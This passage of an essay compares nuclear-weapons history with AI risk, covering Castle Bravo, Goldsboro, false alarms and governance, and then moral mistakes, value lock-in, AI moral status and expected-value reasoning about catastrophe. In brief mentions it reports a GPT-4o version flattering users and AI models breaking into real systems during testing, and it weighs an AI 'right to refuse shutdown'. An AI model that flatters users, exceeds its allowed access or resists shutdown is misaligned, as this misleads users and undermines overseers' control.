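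Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), however, write in the official history *Castle Bravo* that 15 megatons was "not a total surprise". The test's scientific staff had asked the designers to calculate an upper limit, and on 18 February the designers radioed back a figure of about that size. The staff used the most probable yield to plan protection for equipment and the highest possible yield to plan protection for people. One commander set the distances for aircraft using a private guess above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet work for institutions that build and manage US weapons, so they have some reason to defend the task force, but they cite the message itself. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 8 megatons as the estimated maximum. Both accounts can be right if 8 megatons was the most the designers expected and the radio message gave the highest yield they could not rule out.

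This weakens Bostrom's comparison somewhat. The Bravo forecast was a best guess, and best guesses are often wrong. The ignition analysis was a deliberate worst case, closer in kind to the 15-megaton limit, which roughly held. But a worst case covers only the dangers that analysts think to include. The Bravo designers had left out lithium-7's contribution, and pessimistic values for the other reactions would not have corrected that omission. Konopinski and his colleagues acknowledged this limitation. Kent notes that they mentioned a "distant probability" of some more complicated kind of burning and asked for further work.

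The people hurt by Bravo suffered mostly from another mistake, which was that the task force had allowed for a bigger explosion but misjudged where the debris would land. Fallout overexposed about 665 islanders and 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) explains that the fishermen's boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the Navy had drawn to keep spies away, not to protect health. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the expected yield, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud do not depend strongly on the size of the explosion. The bomb also stood on a reef, and the coral debris it threw into the sky made the fallout nearby heavier.

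### One switch at Goldsboro

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that the crew were supposed to remove by hand. On one bomb the power came on, the parachute opened and the timer ran. When the bomb hit the ground, it sent its firing signal. A single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", prevented the explosion. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes safety engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for such components, who knew of 30-odd other incidents in which the same kind of switch had operated by accident.

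The second bomb fell without its parachute, so its high-voltage battery never came on. Only a crew member was meant to turn the bomb's switch to "armed", but *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) reports that the impact turned it, while also damaging the contacts it needed to work.

Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* summarises a Sandia expert's conclusion that two of the Goldsboro bomb's four safety mechanisms were not effective in the air and a third failed during the fall. If four mechanisms each fail independently in one of every 100 accidents, all four will fail together in one of every 100 million. In an accident violent enough to defeat three of them at once, the chance that all four fail is one in 100. Less than two and a half years before Goldsboro, an officer had told President Eisenhower that the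 probability of an accidental detonation "approaches zero".

### The false alarms of 1980 and 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket flames. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged the alarm false. His main reason, according to the Arms Control Association, was that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that ground radar showed nothing.

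Popular accounts that credit Petrov with saving the world probably go too far. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, stresses that the Soviet Union had centralised control of its nuclear weapons from the beginning. Several levels of command stood above Petrov, and the leadership would probably have waited for explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything. Still, the error had passed through a system built to prevent such errors, when both governments were unusually afraid of each other.

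The United States had its own false alarm in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made warning displays show large numbers of Soviet missiles. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes this as one of the few real examples of how people, organisations and information interact in decisions about nuclear weapons. Such examples matter for any plan to use AI in warning systems. A current language model could probably reproduce Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles, but nobody can test such a system on real nuclear wars, as Wiener saw in 1960.

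Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, describe the decades since 1945 as a series of "disturbing close calls". Aghlani (2015), in an article also called *Too Close for Comfort*, counts 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone almost used nuclear weapons inadvertently. We can't tell from the count how close each case came to nuclear use. If each had a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, the world had about a 25 percent chance of getting through all 13; if each had a 1 percent chance, it had about an 88 percent chance. Survival is some evidence that the risk was closer to 1 percent per case, but it is quite compatible with 10 percent.

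### Whether good organisations prevent accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan used the American record to test two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The first came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, who had studied why aircraft carriers and air traffic control had so few disasters. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and a habit of learning from small failures. The second came from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are "normal", meaning unavoidable, wherever a system's parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads too fast to stop.

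Sagan had expected the record of the nuclear forces to support the optimists, but he concluded that Perrow's theory explained it better. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. The alarm set off the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there, thinking war had begun, ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons.

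Backup systems could also create dangers. In 1968 a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its mission was to watch the radar station there so that commanders could tell whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken cable. If the aircraft had hit the station or a bomb had gone off, the loss of contact would have looked very much like an attack.

The optimists can answer that no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion or a war. Sandia's engineers saw that Goldsboro fits both theories. One of them remarked that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that all but one switch operated. I think many readers will find Sagan more convincing, because the same kind of switch had failed elsewhere and nothing in the design explains why it held that day.

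AI developers meet some of the optimists' conditions and fail others. They can learn from small failures far more easily than a bomber force can, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But while air traffic controllers refine the same procedures for decades, AI companies replace their main product every few months, so experience with one model may not help them much with the next.

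### Testing the analogy

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium, for every bomb | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Who has it | Nine states | Many companies and states, and millions of users |
| Use | Obvious at once | Often hidden |
| Deterrence | Strong between states | Weak against anonymous users |
| Defence | Very limited | Possible in many fields |
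| Civilian benefit | Almost none from the weapon itself | Large, from the same system |
| Who can make the worst mistake | Leaders, crews, warning officers, designers | Developers, operators and perhaps users |

The most important difference is that nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, whereas a trained AI model is a file. That scarcity has prevented what Nick Bostrom calls "easy nukes", nuclear weapons that individuals could make from common materials. Anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it at almost no cost, and its owner cannot recall the copies.

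Advanced chips are AI's best counterpart to fissile material. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are detectable, sellers can refuse buyers, officials can count the chips, and a handful of companies dominate the supply.

Chips are only a partial counterpart to nuclear material, because a developer needs the most chips during training. Running the finished model for one user takes far fewer, so chip controls do little once someone has released or stolen the model. A customer can also rent chips in another country without importing any.

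The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability also falls over time, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 55 of the same chips in five years. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a given ability, and they work best for the most advanced models, which still take enormous clusters to train.

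### Hidden use and deterrence

A nuclear explosion is obvious, and satellites can count missile silos. But misuse of AI can go unnoticed for months, as can a fault that makes a model give slightly bad advice. This makes AI harder to police. It also means an AI mistake may do most of its damage slowly, giving people who look for it time to stop it.

Deterrence works only if the victim can retaliate and knows whom to punish. Bostrom describes how both superpowers had secure second-strike forces by the mid-1960s, meaning that enough weapons, especially on submarines, would survive any first attack to retaliate. Neither side could gain by striking first. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 100 if punished. The attacker should expect a net loss if the chance of being identified is above 10 percent. A missile leaves little doubt about where it came from, but an anonymous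 criminal using a stolen account may face only a 5 percent chance of being identified, and would then expect a net gain from attacking.

Deterrence also does nothing to prevent honest mistakes. It can make them worse, since forces that must be ready to retaliate within minutes have little time to find out that an alarm is false.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect that if a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by spying and cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, this threatens sabotage before the dangerous system exists, so it avoids the problem of tracing an attack afterwards.

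Threatening to strike a rival's AI projects to deter a bid for dominance creates a problem of early warning. A government would have to distinguish such a bid from an ordinary commercial training run and judge how close it was to success. Detecting a missile launch is a much simpler task, yet Soviet early-warning satellites gave a false alarm in 1983. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest clearer rules about escalation and building data centres far from cities, which would limit the harm from a mistaken strike but would not make one less likely.

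### Defence, benefits and fatal mistakes

No country can reliably stop a large missile attack. Many AI-assisted attacks have ordinary remedies, such as installing a software patch or screening a DNA order, though these often arrive late. In this respect AI compares favourably with nuclear weapons overall, though biological attacks are the most likely exception.

AI's civilian value, however, makes restraint harder, because a state that limits AI may lose some of its benefits. A state that gives up its warheads loses no medicine or electricity. Nuclear power does share materials with weapons, but inspectors can tell the two uses apart fairly well, because most reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent and weapons typically need about 90 percent. AI has no comparable threshold, since finding security flaws takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them.

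The risk of a catastrophic error depends on how likely each actor is to make one, not only on how many actors could. Suppose each of nine nuclear states has a one-in-1,000 chance of making such an error each year. The chance of at least one in a century is 59 percent. If a million organisations use AI and each has a one-in-a-billion chance each year, the chance over a century is under 10 percent. Many users can therefore be safer than a few governments if each user has little power. The calculation fails if the organisations share a flawed model, or if some of them gain far more power than the rest.

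### The case for the comparison

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signatories need only believe that the worst outcomes from AI are comparable in size to those from nuclear war and likely enough to deserve attention. They can believe this without thinking that AI works like a bomb, so the fact that software can be copied does not refute the statement.

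The sentence's modesty is also its weakness, because it contains no argument or probability. Signatures are weaker evidence than Konopinski's equations. The heads of the companies had an interest in presenting their products as powerful, but also in avoiding regulation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues more specifically that governments already treat AI as a source of military power, and should track advanced chips and guard the files of dangerous models much as they guard fissile material. The analogy need not be exact. A few years of control may be enough to build defences if only large projects can produce the most dangerous models and their owners can keep the files secure.

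### The case for "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. A new ability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Where errors can do serious harm, as in hospitals, adoption is slower still, which gives people time to find faults.

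Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a model is dangerous in itself, as a warhead is. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the message is for marketing or fraud, and much of the protection therefore has to sit outside the model, for example in email filters. They consider non-proliferation hard to enforce. They also consider it brittle, because society would rely on a few companies' models and one flaw or leak could undo the whole scheme. They prefer resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

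Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

The normal-technology argument is strongest where harm requires many people to adopt a system. It is weaker for attackers, who need no regulator's approval and can start using a new tool within days. The evidence so far is mixed. In biology, a lack of practical skill has limited what novices can do with AI, as the argument would predict. In computer security, attackers have adopted AI quickly and many defenders have been slow.

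Slow adoption also gives no protection against an accident that happens before release. If a nuclear bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, the first test would have been enough to do it. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems while their makers were testing them. The damage was small, but it didn't depend on anyone adopting the models.

### Which lessons carry over

The Bravo task force's rule for protecting people could apply directly to AI. A developer can plan its business around what a new model will probably be able to do, while designing its safeguards for the most dangerous abilities it cannot rule out. The islanders' fate shows the rule's limits, because a large safety margin against one danger does not protect people from another that nobody has examined. Developers therefore also need outsiders who are free to look for dangers they have missed.

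A second lesson is that a record without accidents may reflect luck. In the late 1960s, US officials set a limit of one in a million per year on the chance of an accidental detonation across the whole arsenal. According to the National Security Archive, Sandia's experts had found by the mid-1970s that they could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some kinds of accident. Senior officials replied that no accidental detonation had happened, so more studies and gradual improvement would be enough. The experts disagreed and named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. A numerical limit is of little use without a way to measure whether a system meets it, and AI companies that adopt such limits will have the same difficulty.

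Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence if people report them. Sandia's 1959 safety study relied on accident records that the armed services were reluctant to hand over, and it recommended a regular channel for reporting every incident. AI companies could share records of their near misses in the same way, though this would reveal some embarrassing faults to competitors.

The lesson about pressure from rivals may transfer to AI most completely, because it depends on how people behave rather than on uranium. Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done if they had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to rule it out. He thinks they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, and many of the American project's scientists carried on after Germany's defeat. Since a race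 can continue after the rival that prompted it has dropped out, AI companies and governments that cite a competitor as their reason to hurry should check how close that competitor is.

The tools that kept nuclear weapons in few hands work much less well for AI. Counting chips and monitoring large data centres may restrain states and the biggest developers for some years, but these measures offer little control over a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. For such models, the useful precedents come from computer security and public health.

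## Higher stakes and moral mistakes

Before the first atomic test, the leaders of the Manhattan Project had to decide how sure they needed to be that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could estimate the probability of that disaster, but how much risk to accept was a moral question, because it depended on how much the world's survival mattered compared with finishing the bomb. When people's actions can have larger effects, they have more reason to check their facts before acting. They also have more reason to check their values, because a false belief about what is right can hurt more people.

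### How sure is sure enough

Suppose an action gains *G* if some belief is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the probability that the belief is right, the expected value of acting is *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*. This is above zero only when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If the gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If the loss is 99 times the gain, it is 99 percent.

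The choice that will probably turn out best can therefore be the wrong one. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) describes a doctor treating a patient with moderate acne. One drug will relieve the acne without curing it. Another has a 90 percent chance of clearing it up and a 10 percent chance of killing the patient. If dying is 100,000 times as bad as keeping some acne, the doctor should be more than 99.999 percent sure that the second drug is safe before prescribing it.

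Scientists face the same problem whenever they accept a hypothesis, because evidence never proves one completely. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they need to be surer when a mistake would be more serious. A chemist should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded. If Arthur Compton really did set a limit of three in a million, the formula implies that losing the world would be about 333,000 times as bad as finishing the bomb was good.

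Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, extended the argument to the earlier stages of research, using studies of the toxic chemical dioxin. A researcher may have to decide whether a doubtful tissue sample shows a tumour. Counting doubtful samples as tumours risks needless regulation, and ignoring them risks letting people be poisoned. An engineer classifying an ambiguous result in an AI safety test faces a similar choice.

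Critics reply that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Those others would then set the threshold, which may be wise where the scientists have a stake in the result. But they would still have to consider how much harm a mistake could do.

The common saying that higher stakes demand more certainty is true only if the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain. If a technology multiplies both by a million, the formula gives the same threshold for acting. Higher stakes always justify more checking, though, because finding out whether a belief is right becomes more valuable. Suppose a belief is 60 percent likely to be right, and the gain and loss are both one unit. Acting at once is worth 0.2 units on average. A test that revealed the truth would let people act only when they were right, which is worth 0.6 units on average, so the test adds 0.4 units.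 With a gain and loss of a million units each, the same test adds 400,000 units.

### Jonas's imperative

Hans Jonas thought modern technology had increased the possible loss in this way. He believed older moral codes took nature's permanence for granted, and he illustrated this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in which people plough the earth and net the sea without exhausting either. Because nobody can foresee everything modern technology will do, he thought people had a duty to admit their ignorance as well as to seek knowledge.

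In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas proposed a new rule that people should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He contrasted it with the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant's test of whether a person could consistently want everyone to act on the same principle. Jonas pointed out that a person can, without contradiction, want humanity to end, or want happiness for people now even if it prevents later generations from existing. A duty to keep humanity going therefore needs some other foundation.

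Jonas looked for that foundation in biology. Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility* that Jonas held that every living thing works to stay alive, so its own existence has value for it. He inferred that value is part of nature and that existence ought to be preferred to nothingness. This inference is doubtful, because a tapeworm also works to stay alive, and nobody concludes that its host has a duty to keep it. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, points to an endnote in which Jonas admitted that his starting point exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views. But even without this foundation, anyone who cares what happens to future people has a reason to accept the imperative.

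Jonas added that when forecasts conflict, people should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". His reasons were that people might lose a great deal and that they are bad at predicting. He also wanted people to imagine disasters deliberately, a method he called the *heuristics of fear*. Unlike fear of one's own death, fear for people who are not yet born takes effort. Jonas also thought people more easily recognise what they value when they picture losing it.

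Suppose one forecast predicts that a technology will bring 10 units of benefit, and an equally credible one predicts 1,000 units of harm. The expected result is a loss of 495 units, so Jonas's rule of following the gloomy forecast gives the right answer. If the forecasts are instead 1,000 units of benefit and 10 of harm, the expected result is a gain of 495 units, and following the rule would be a mistake. The rule works only where the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Jonas had such cases in mind, since he held that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity.

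The ban on gambling with existence is hard to apply if extinction counts as an infinite loss. Almost any action has some tiny chance of leading to extinction, and so does refraining from it, so every option would be infinitely bad. Rendall answers that human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities still matter. He defends Jonas's imperative as a practical rule that will usually give better results than calculating each case separately, provided people reserve it for a few apocalyptic dangers.

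Scholars disagree about how well-founded a danger must be for Jonas's rule to apply. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, reads Jonas as holding that the mere possibility of the worst is enough, which would make his rule stricter than most precautionary laws. Rendall quotes a passage in which Jonas limits the rule to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster" and excludes fearful fantasies. People could follow only the narrower version, because anyone can imagine a disaster resulting from anything.

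Jonas also argued, in a remark quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, that people prophesy doom to avert it, so it would be unjust to mock them when things turn out well. That is fair to the prophets, but it makes their record hard to judge, because a false alarm and a successful warning can look the same afterwards.

The ban on gambling with humanity's *essence* is harder to apply. Jonas worried, for example, about greatly extending the human lifespan. He reasoned that if people stopped dying, they would have to stop having children, and the world would lose people who see it for the first time. Someone else might think preventing billions of deaths would be humanity's greatest achievement. Better forecasts would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what matters.

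### Wrong about the facts, wrong about what matters

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives an example of how factual and moral mistakes can lead to the same crime. One man, mistaken about the facts, supports genocide against Jews because he believes they are plotting to overthrow civilisation. Another, mistaken about morality, supports it because he believes genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus. Williams does not think either man is much guiltier than the other, and their victims suffer equally.

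A factual mistake usually produces a surprise, such as a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy, but a moral mistake may produce exactly what everyone expected. Suppose the designers of a hospital's AI system think that the pain of some group of patients matters less, and they build the system to treat it that way. The system will pass every test they write. Releasing it gradually would not help, because the designers would see nothing wrong at any stage.

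Many mistakes combine factual and moral errors. A person who boils lobsters alive may be wrong about whether lobsters feel pain, or about how much their pain matters. Scientists can help determine whether lobsters feel pain, but someone who dismisses all animal suffering will not care what they find.

### The case for an unknown moral catastrophe

Williams argues that our society is probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. He calls such a wrong a *moral catastrophe* if it is serious, large in scale and the responsibility of many people. His guide to scale is a million victims a year, roughly the number of Jews killed each year in the Holocaust.

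The first of his two arguments is an induction from history. Nearly every past society had terrible moral blind spots, yet many of its members sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans prided themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. We are about as sure of our values as they were of theirs, so we are probably wrong about something too.

His other argument, which doesn't rely on history, is that a society can go badly wrong in many ways, including over who has moral standing, how severely to punish, how much to give to the poor and what we owe to future people. Suppose a society has 15 separate practices and is 95 percent confident that each one is acceptable. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 15 are acceptable is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 percent.

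The figure depends on the assumption that the errors are independent. If the same underlying error would make all 15 practices wrong together, the chance of no catastrophe is 95 percent. If at most one could be wrong, it is 25 percent. Williams points out that many of the possible errors exclude each other, since a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks that a full list would be much longer than 15 and that many of the doubts would exceed 5 percent.

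One weakness of the historical argument is that it relies on our ability to see what earlier societies got wrong. If that ability is real, people have made moral progress, and later societies should have fewer blind spots. Modern democracies also let many more of the people affected by a wrong complain about it. Williams replies that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up with racial segregation. His reply is persuasive about recent history, but it becomes weaker with each generation that improves.

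Both arguments assume that a whole society can be wrong about morality. People who think morality is only what a society accepts will reject this, but they then have to explain what was wrong with Nazis who sincerely believed they were acting rightly.

An argument of this kind is hard to act on because we cannot use it to identify the mistake. Avoiding every suspect practice is impossible, because fighting fewer wars may mean abandoning people to a tyrant. Williams also rejects having people do as little as possible, because they would neglect those who need help and would never learn to do better. He recommends faster intellectual progress, especially in ethics, and a society that can change course quickly once it finds the mistake. He is willing to accept large sacrifices for this, including less privacy and more austere lives, but he concedes that such measures might themselves be wrongs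 that later people have to reverse.

### How power spreads a wrong or locks it in

The harm from a moral mistake depends on how many people it reaches and how long it lasts. A practice that wrongs a million people a year for 50 years has 50 million victims. If technology doubles the number wronged each year and makes the practice last 500 years, it has a billion victims.

AI could widen the reach of a moral mistake because so many people use the same few systems. Among thousands of schools, courts and newspapers, some usually dissent from the common view, which gives others an alternative to compare it with. If they all relied on the same model, a false moral assumption in its training could affect all of them at once and leave no dissenter to point it out.

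AI might also make moral mistakes last longer. Moral change has often come when a generation of officials retired and their successors saw things differently. A government that replaced officials with software could have it apply one generation's values indefinitely. This danger is greatest where a few people control the software and nobody can remove them.

Values or institutions are *locked in* when they become fixed for a very long time. In William MacAskill's example, recounted by Persson and Savulescu, locking in the dominant values of the eighteenth century would have preserved slavery and discrimination against women to this day. Many thoughtful people of the time would have been happy for their values to become permanent. MacAskill also describes a historical pattern of early flexibility followed by rigidity. Early Christians' attitude to infanticide may once have been undecided,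 but it then stayed fixed for well over a thousand years. If AI systems are now at the flexible stage, the values their developers choose may be much easier to change today than later.

Keeping the future open is difficult. MacAskill describes a *lock-in paradox*, in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as tolerance, to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu add that a tolerant society leaves room for intolerant groups, which may grow, win a violent struggle and impose their values permanently.

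The paradox is less severe if people lock in methods of correction and leave the answers open. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and prevented further amendments on the subject, but the states did not ratify it. Williams uses it as an example of what to avoid, and he recommends *sunset clauses*, which make a law lapse unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. A company could similarly require a new decision every year or two about how its models handle disputed moral questions. But methods of correction can also fail, for example when a majority that can change any rule abolishes elections.

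### Artificial minds

The moral status of AI systems is a hard case because people could make a grave mistake by granting it or by denying it. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that if one being deserves moral consideration and another does not, there must be some relevant difference between them. An AI system could in principle have all the psychological and social features that matter in a human being. It would then deserve similar consideration, and its makers might owe it more than they owe a human stranger, just as parents owe more to their children.

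This shows that some possible AI system would have moral status, but not that any existing one does. If a company wrongly denied that its systems could suffer, it might mistreat millions of beings, because it can copy a mind as easily as any other file. If it wrongly granted them rights, it might sacrifice real people's interests for machines that feel nothing. A right not to be switched off would also remove an important safeguard against dangerous systems.

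The threshold formula helps here if it is applied to each protection separately. Suppose that withholding a protection would do 100 units of harm if the systems can suffer, while granting it would do 20 units of harm to people if the systems can't. The protection is then worth granting if the chance that the systems can suffer is above one in six. If granting it would do 900 units of harm to people, the chance would have to be above 90 percent. A ban on training systems to show distress for entertainment would burden people little, so it might be justified at a much lower probability of suffering than a right to refuse shutdown would be.

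If a million copies make both kinds of mistake a million times worse, the thresholds stay the same, but finding out whether the systems feel anything becomes far more valuable. Small degrees of consciousness can also add up, as Williams argues with the example of the hundred million pigs slaughtered each year in the United States. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrong of killing is proportional to consciousness, the slaughter is as bad as killing a million people.

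Schwitzgebel and Garza suggested that designers should avoid creating systems whose moral status is unclear, and should make each system look and behave in ways that prompt reactions suited to its real status. Following this advice would prevent the dilemma. However, philosophers disagree about what makes a being conscious, so a company trying to follow it would not know which designs to avoid. Even a good scientific test of machine feeling would not settle how much the feelings should count.

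### The stakes of holding back

The threshold formula assumed that doing nothing costs nothing, which is often false. Williams cites a remark by Nick Bostrom that delaying a cure for old age by one year would mean more deaths than the population of Canada. If doing nothing costs *C*, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*L* − *C*) / (*L* + *G*)

If an action would bring a gain of 1 if it succeeds and a loss of 99 if it fails, and waiting loses nothing, people should be 99 percent sure of success before they act. If waiting brings a loss of 49, they need be only 50 percent sure. Jonas's caution about longer lives could therefore lead to deaths, which his rule leaves out unless they count as part of the doom. But a short delay usually just postpones a benefit, while extinction or lock-in would destroy it permanently.

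Greater power also helps people correct moral mistakes, though it can't bring back those who have already died. If a country decided that eating meat was a great wrong, it would have to retrain half a million meat workers and change what its farms grow, and a rich country could do that more easily than a poor one. Williams gives another example in which people discover that dolphins are self-aware and that fishing nets kill them. They would need engineers to design safer nets as well as philosophers to explain why it mattered.

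AI might reduce moral mistakes by giving better advice. A patient AI adviser could ask a factory owner to consider a worker's point of view, or show a voter the best argument for the other side. But developers have to train it on somebody's judgements about what good advice is, and one version of GPT-4o learned to flatter its users because users rewarded flattery. If billions of people consulted the same adviser, they might make fewer moral mistakes but share the ones that remained, and those would be especially hard to notice.

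### Whose stakes rise

Most people's individual decisions will still have very little effect. Jonas accepted this, and addressed his imperative to public policy because he was concerned with the combined effect of many actions. Coyne observes that he rarely sees the harm his consumption contributes to, since the pollution and landfill are somewhere else.

A tiny share of a huge harm can still matter. If 100 million customers together cause a million deaths, each customer's share is a hundredth of a death, which is a larger risk than most people would knowingly impose on a stranger. But one customer who stops buying may prevent no deaths, while a law could change what all the customers do.

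The stakes therefore rise most for people whose choices many others have to live with, such as legislators, military commanders and the developers who decide how a widely used model treats disputed moral questions. They rise much less for a user, unless the system gives that user a rare ability, such as making a biological weapon. Jonas also noted that those who hold such power answer mainly to people alive now, because "the non-existent has no lobby". A developer can lower the stakes of a moral choice by making it easy to reverse and by letting different users and countries choose differently. This has limits, because a developer who let every user decide whose suffering counts would only pass the mistake on to users.

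## Weighing expected benefits against catastrophe

Developers can make many choices about AI easy to reverse, but human extinction would be permanent. If advanced AI has some chance of causing it, the people who build it need to show that the benefits are worth the risk.

The best case for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, starts with the deaths it might prevent. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, as Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence might cure those diseases and restore old people to youthful health. It might also help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and may die in surgery, but will die before long without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian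 roulette because anyone who refuses to play that game is safe.

People often accept a larger worst case in exchange for better results overall. A jet crash can kill several hundred people, far more than a stagecoach accident could, but jet passengers are much safer per mile. AI may already offer smaller gains of this kind in road safety and medical diagnosis. But human extinction, unlike a plane crash, would leave no one to benefit from the technology.

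### The acceptance test

Suppose people can take a single gamble that has a probability *d* of destroying everything, and that this outcome counts as zero. The gamble has the higher expected value if

(1 − *d*) × value of the improved future > value of the present path

or, rearranged, if

*d* < 1 − (value of the present path / value of the improved future)

If the present path is worth 100 and the improved future 110, the highest acceptable risk is about 9 percent. If the improved future is worth 400, the highest acceptable risk rises to 75 percent. This is equivalent to the threshold formula for moral mistakes, with the present path as the possible loss and the improvement as the possible gain.

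As with that formula, the acceptable risk rises if doing nothing is also dangerous. If the present path has a 10 percent chance of ending in some other catastrophe that AI would prevent, its expected value falls from 100 to 90, and the acceptable risk for a future worth 110 doubles to about 18 percent.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to put values on both sides. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that preceded a 2024 journal article, asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. His reasoning goes like this:

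1. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. This comes from valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million. It is about six times what an average person consumes in a year.
2. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 percent.
3. The same year carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. For each future year at stake, that costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's.
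4. A gain of 10 percent exceeds a cost of 6 percent, so the society should continue.
5. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. The society should stop when it is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent from the beginning, so the society should never start. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations. His assumption of 10 percent growth, five times the American average of the past 150 years, is deliberately generous to AI.

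The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of life then rises so slowly that the society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a total risk of 4 percent, and when γ is 3, after about two and a half years, with a risk of 2 percent.

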